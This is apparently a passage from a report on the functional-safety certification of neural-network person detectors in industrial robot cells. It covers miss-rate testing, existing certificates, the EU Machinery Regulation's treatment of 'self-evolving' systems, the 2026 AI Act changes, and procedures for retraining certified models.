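Engineers can support the braking claim by measuring stopping distances, and they can use existing methods to assign a performance level to the safety controller behind the fallback claim. The search claim is less certain, because even a search that finds nothing may have missed something.

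Detection is the weakest claim. Testing each group with about 3,000 staged entries is feasible, but even with no misses, it would support a miss rate of only about one in 1,000. At ten entries an hour, that would produce 10,000 times the hourly rate of dangerous failures allowed under PL d, which the robot requires. Adding a second detector with an error correlation of 0.1 would reduce this to about 1,000 times the limit.

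Strengthening the other claims doesn't make up for missed detections, because the braking proof applies only to people the system has located and the fallback reacts only to faults it can detect. Simulation could reveal more weaknesses, but the miss rate measured in simulation would still need checking against real cases of people entering the area.

The factory could close the gap by using a safety-rated laser scanner to stop the arm and the cameras only to slow it earlier, which would avoid some abrupt stops. If the cameras missed a person, the scanner would still protect them. The factory would lose part of the productivity gain, though, because an AGV that enters the scanner's field would also stop the arm.

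### What has a certificate

NeuraSafe, a camera sensor with a neural network from the Czech company Invanta, already has a functional safety certificate. According to Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025), it meets SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508. CPI Worldwide describes Invanta's system as a camera and a computing unit whose neural network analyses the video. The trade paper Technický týdeník reports that TÜV issued the certificate and that the sensor can slow a robot when someone enters an outer zone and stop it when they enter an inner one.

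SIL 1 may be enough for the small, slow arms in Class I of ISO 10218, but other industrial robots need PL d. Technický týdeník therefore overgeneralizes when it presents the sensor as a reliable replacement for physical barriers.

Invanta's announcement also gives no miss rate, detection capability or conditions of use, so it is unclear whether the assessors examined how reliably the network recognises people or mainly assessed the electronics, the conventional software and the development process. By contrast, exida's certificate for Sonair's ultrasonic sensor names the safety function and gives the failure rates.

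No public certificate yet clearly covers a learned person detector at PL d. The Mantis MR-1 is certified to that level, but Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot* describes its detection as range-based. Fraunhofer IKS discussed PROTECT with robot users and TÜV representatives in late 2025 and still calls the safety of AI components an open issue.

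### Digit and NVIDIA's Halos platform

Agility Robotics is preparing a human detection system for its humanoid Digit on NVIDIA's Halos platform. The platform's hardware, IGX Thor, is a computer module that runs AI models. It includes a "safety island", a processor with its own power supply and clocks, which NVIDIA describes as capable of SIL 3. The basic software, Halos Core, is certified to automotive safety standards, but neither the safety island nor the certified software makes a trained model better at recognising people.

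| What the certificate covers | What it can show | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Dangerous faults in the electronics are rare, or the system detects them | IGX Thor's safety island, designed for use up to SIL 3 | Whether the software and the model are correct |
| Conventional software | Programs follow their specification and do not disturb each other | Halos Core | Whether the model recognises people |
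| Learned function | The system detects people at a stated rate under declared conditions | Digit's human detection, still in preparation | Whether the factory stays within those conditions |

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* tells customers to check which configuration and scope the hardware's certification documents cover.

Agility has also joined NVIDIA's inspection lab. The lab checks whether a customer has integrated the platform correctly and issues an inspection certificate, which the customer takes to an outside body such as TÜV Rheinland for final certification. For Digit, the inspection covers the safety software, the AI components and cybersecurity. NVIDIA calls the lab's reviews independent, and the lab is an accredited inspection body. But NVIDIA also sells the platform being inspected, so the outside body's decision will carry more weight.

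Another Halos example shows how much can depend on the learned function. An autonomous forklift often stops inside a trailer because its own sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. External cameras with a trained model monitor the loading area. A program on the safety island switches off the forklift's onboard protection when the cameras detect nobody there, and switches it back on when they detect a worker.

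If the model misses that worker, the protection can stay off even when the safety island works perfectly. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this design as a safety concept, an earlier stage than certifying a finished forklift system.

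## Who certifies, under which law, and what happens after an update

From 20 January 2027, a company that sells a robot cell in the EU must follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006. Most makers will still be able to assess their own machines, but for some learned safety functions a notified body must examine the design. Whether this applies to a detector trained to recognise people depends on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation doesn't define.

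### Which products need a notified body

Annex I of the Regulation has two lists, Part A and Part B, and products in Part A always need a notified body. Points 5 and 6 of Part A cover machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. Point 5 applies to safety components sold separately, and point 6 to systems built into a machine.

Part B includes devices that detect people. Makers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that are specific to the product and cover every relevant requirement. Machines on neither list, including ordinary industrial robots, need only the maker's own assessment.

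For the casting cell, the result depends on whether a *frozen* model, one that stops learning before it is sold, counts as self-evolving:

| Trained model | If frozen models count | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector sold separately | Notified body (Part A) | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover it fully (Part B) |
| Person detector that the cell's maker builds in | Notified body, for the detector only (Part A) | Maker's own assessment |
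| Model that only finds castings | Maker's own assessment | Maker's own assessment |

Existing standards don't fully cover learned detectors, so a detector sold separately currently needs assessment by a notified body on either reading. The dispute matters most for detectors that makers build into their own machines.

The usual procedure is *type examination*. The notified body studies the technical documents, tests a specimen and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The maker then ensures that every unit matches the specimen. For built-in detectors, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) confirm that the notified body assesses only the embedded system, not the whole machine. An integrator who buys and installs a certified detector does not need to have the machine certified again for that reason alone, but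 still has to assess the cell.

### What makers have to build in and record

The essential safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation include several for machines that learn or act with some autonomy:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards from any foreseeable, intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
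- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

A self-evolving machine must also record data on its safety software's decisions and keep the data for a year. For all safety software, a log of interventions and of versions uploaded after the sale must be available for five years. The Regulation does not specify which data describe a decision, so the decision record might meet the rule and still omit every person the detector missed.

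National authorities can ask for the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance. Source code is less useful for checking a trained detector, whose behaviour depends mainly on millions of numerical parameters that nobody can read like a program. A more helpful documentation rule applies when safety depends on sensor data. It requires the maker to describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits and the data, development, testing and validation processes.

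None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate. The Regulation requires that errors in the control system's logic do not lead to hazardous situations, which no trained detector can guarantee. If the state of the art does not allow a maker to meet an objective fully, the Regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible. The maker and the notified body therefore have to decide whether a detector comes close enough.

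### Does a frozen model evolve?

Nearly all trained detectors that a company might use today are frozen, as TR 5469 requires for safety functions.

Recital 55 of the preamble, in the version from the Council of the European Union, exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, which suggests that it is exempt. But a developer trained it instead of programming it, so it may not meet the second condition.

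According to Recital 54, lawmakers wanted an outside check because dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity can make harm more likely and more severe. A frozen detector depends on data and is opaque, so this reasoning applies to it too.

The wording of Annex III favours the narrower reading. It refers to a machine's "learning phase" and to the evolution of its behaviour during its life cycle, which suggests a system that changes after the sale. But the annex also forbids changes that could create a hazard. Few makers could show that a safety function that keeps learning will never make such a change, so under the narrower reading points 5 and 6 would apply to hardly any products.

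The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the broader view that a frozen network counts as self-evolving, arguing that the network learned its behaviour and can respond to new patterns. The second reason is weak, since a simple formula fitted to data also responds to new inputs without evolving. Intertek sells assessments, so it benefits from a broad definition, and it does not name the experts whose interpretations it cites.

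Official guidance has been slow to appear. A group of experts is drafting a guide to the Regulation for the European Commission. Its subgroup on AI safety functions had 41 members in November 2025 (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025), and three teams were to write drafts by 12 January 2026. In April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions", which had led the subgroup's leader to write a new base text.

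On 5 November 2026, the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of the guide to the Machinery Regulation, none of them on AI safety functions. The drafting group had not yet fully approved the AI chapter, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a regularly updated article by a supplier of compliance software. The finished guide will not be binding, so a court could still depart from it.

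The narrower reading fits the word "evolving" better, but the broader one fits the reasons for the rule. Until the question is settled, a maker that builds a learned detector into a robot takes less legal risk by going to a notified body. If it certifies the detector without one and an authority later decides that one was required, it may have to withdraw or recall the machines.

### What changed in July 2026

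Some learned safety components had been due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply directly.

The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the Parliament and the member states. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and incident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the original timetable, all of the AI Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027.

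Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, high-risk systems that follow the standards listed under the AI Act will be presumed to conform to the corresponding requirements. It is less clear whether this presumption covers the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour, which are independent of the AI Act.

The dispute over frozen models also affects the new requirements, because they will apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the July change, explain the two conditions for being high-risk. The system must be a safety component or itself a regulated product, and the product must need third-party assessment. If a frozen detector built into a cell doesn't count as self-evolving, the second condition isn't met, and the detector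 would need neither a notified body nor compliance with the new AI requirements.

The maker's stated purpose does not always determine whether the first condition is met. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. It is still a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. By the same logic, a learned motion planner could be a safety component if nothing else stops the arm from hitting someone. Regulation 2026/1744 introduced a definition that clarifies what counts as a safety function but keeps this second test, based on the consequences of failure.

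### The cases for industry and for workers

Industry mainly argues that two overlapping laws make companies assess the same risks and document the same tests twice. EU lawmakers largely accepted this argument. In the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744, they cite possible overlaps and the specific nature of the machinery sector, and acknowledge that late standards had made it harder than expected to comply with the AI Act.

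Companies also wanted more time to meet the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements. Many position papers asked for a delay, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), but in April the Commission did not expect to grant one.

The argument about duplication is sound, but it doesn't justify the delay. For about 18 months after January 2027, learned safety functions will have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the AI Act's more detailed requirements on data quality and accuracy.

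Trade unions have another reason to object. The AI Act obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. This duty no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission does not have to carry it over, though other EU and national laws on informing employees may fill the gap. The logs required by the Machinery Regulation are also meant only for authorities that check compliance, so the Regulation gives injured workers and works councils no right to see them.

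Unions can also point out that a non-binding guide is a poor substitute for clear law. At the April meeting, the European Trade Union Institute asked whether the guide could settle an ambiguity about seat belts on mobile machines. Member states warned that courts would ultimately follow the legal text. Courts would also follow the legal text, not the guide, when deciding what "self-evolving" means.

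### The United States and China

In the United States, no federal agency approves industrial robots before they go on sale. The law puts the main duty on employers, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national version of ISO 10218:2025, is voluntary, but inspectors can use such standards as evidence that a hazard was recognised.

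Makers can ask private certifiers to test their products. UL, for example, certified the SR-1 monitoring system. A buyer may insist on a certificate, but a US maker can lawfully sell a robot with a learned person detector without showing it to an assessor. The employer then has to judge whether the detector is good enough, usually with much less information than the maker has.

China relies more on national standards. Its GB 11291 series adopted earlier editions of ISO 10218, the 2006 edition for robots and the 2011 edition for robot systems. Accredited bodies test robots under the voluntary China Robot certification scheme.

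A company that exports to the EU must meet EU requirements despite these differences. Under the Machinery Regulation, an importer must make sure the manufacturer has completed the right assessment procedure. A US or Chinese certificate can provide useful test results, but it can't replace a notified body's certificate where the Regulation requires one.

### One update through the system

Suppose the casting cell has a certified person detector, and the detector often misses workers wearing the factory's new overalls. The cell's maker adds pictures of the overalls to the training data, retrains the model and sends the factory a new version.

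Under the Machinery Regulation, an update is a *substantial modification* only if all of the following are true:

- The maker did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The machine therefore needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or new measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The maker planned this update, so it isn't a substantial modification. But the maker must tell the notified body about any change to the certified design that may affect compliance, and must get additional approval for that change. Retraining can affect how the system detects every worker, so this rule will nearly always apply to it.

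The outcome may differ if the factory retrains the model without the maker. Suppose the new version recognises the overalls but misses crouching workers, and the factory has to connect a laser scanner to the safety controller to protect them. The factory has then made a substantial modification, so it becomes the legal manufacturer of the modified machine and has to carry out the conformity assessment.

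If the factory can solve the problem by reinstalling the old version, no new protective device is necessary, so the update arguably falls outside the definition, even though it endangered people while it was running. The employer would still be responsible under workplace safety law. The definition is also still being worked on for the guide, and the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported "slow progress" after two meetings.

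If the model had been used only to locate castings, the maker could have updated it without involving a notified body. The maker would still have to check that the new version can't, for instance, cause the arm to lift two castings at once, which would lengthen its stopping distance.

#### What to test again

The Regulation leaves the choice of tests to the notified body. If the cameras and computer stay the same, the failure rate of the electronics doesn't change. The braking proof also remains valid if the new model responds as quickly as the old one, which engineers can measure.

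Detection has to be tested again for every group of people. Suppose the original evidence consisted of 3,000 staged entries for each of five groups, such as crouching workers and people carrying boxes. Repeating all 15,000 at one a minute would take 250 hours.

Recordings can save much of this work. If the maker kept the video and each entry lasts three seconds, the new model can process the 12.5 hours of video per camera overnight. The maker then only has to stage 3,000 new entries with the new overalls, which takes 50 hours. The recordings can be reused only if the cameras and the hall have not changed. Ideally, the notified body keeps them where the developers cannot access them.

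#### A change plan agreed in advance

Retraining would be easier if the maker and the notified body agreed in advance which changes are acceptable. A plan for the detector could contain these rules:

- The maker may change the training images and the model's parameters, but not the cameras, the type of network or the conditions of use.
- Each version must pass the recorded tests without a miss in any group, and new staged tests for any group that is added.
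- For its first month, the new version runs beside a laser scanner that still stops the arm.
- If the scanner detects someone the model missed, the factory returns to the previous version.

The Machinery Regulation partly allows for planned updates, because it excludes changes that the maker planned from its definition of substantial modification. But its rules on type examination include no procedure for approving a series of future versions at once. The AI Act lets providers define some changes in advance for systems that keep learning after sale, and the US medical device regulator accepts similar plans. However, the Commission is not required to carry the AI Act's rule over to machinery.

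A plan also has to allow for the number of versions. The month beside the scanner matters because a detector retrained every three months has 20 versions during a five-year certificate, enough for an unsafe one to pass the tests by luck.

#### Continuous certification

Another approach is to approve the process that produces each version. Van der Zwaan (2026), chief product officer at the software tools company Solid Sands, argues that the Regulation calls for assurance that keeps pace with change, and that freezing software indefinitely conflicts with this. The Regulation does provide for software changes, for example by requiring logs of new versions. But type examination still requires approval for each change that may affect compliance, so it allows updates in steps rather than continuously.

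*Full quality assurance* comes closer to continuous certification. The notified body approves the maker's system for designing, testing and producing machines, then monitors whether the maker follows it. The maker could build automatic tests into this system, as the ConCerT project plans to do for every new software version. However, an outside assessor may never look at the miss rate of a particular version. The notified body could compensate by testing some versions itself, using recordings the maker has not seen.

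### Are there enough assessors and standards?

It is hard to tell whether there are enough notified bodies with the skills to assess learned safety functions. The rules for authorising them under the Machinery Regulation have applied since January 2024, but a body's authorisation does not show how many AI specialists it employs or how long a manufacturer has to wait for an assessment.

The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery lists 13 specialist groups, including ones for woodworking machines, refuse trucks and safety components. None is devoted to AI, and a temporary working group wrote the recommendations on points 5 and 6. In 2025 the group recommended that notified bodies for products under those points meet some of the AI Act's requirements on independence and competence, without needing full authorisation under that Act. The notified bodies will have to revise this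 recommendation because it relies on a provision that no longer applies directly to machinery.

There is a shortage of standards for the new Regulation. About 800 harmonised standards support the old directive. Reviewers had nearly finished checking around 670 of them against the Regulation by April 2026, according to the European Commission. Where a standard does not cover new requirements, such as those on AI, the Commission will list it with a restriction. A maker can then still use the standard for guards or emergency stops, but can't rely on it to show that a learned detector is safe.

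Work on cybersecurity standards is further along. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC aimed to publish EN 50742, which covers protecting machines against tampering, in October 2026. As late as September, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) updated the list of standards for the old directive.

Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until their expiry dates, which spreads some of the work over time. If a product with one of these certificates must also meet new AI or cybersecurity requirements, its maker can apply for a supplementary certificate covering only those requirements. This may help with sensors already on the market, but a new learned detector will need a full assessment.

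Better standards could eventually reduce the need for notified bodies. Under the Machinery Regulation, high-risk products belong in Part A if, for example, they lack harmonised standards or the methods for assessing their risks are uncertain. Once these reasons no longer apply, the Commission can move learned safety functions to Part B. Makers that follow the standards in full could then certify their detectors themselves.
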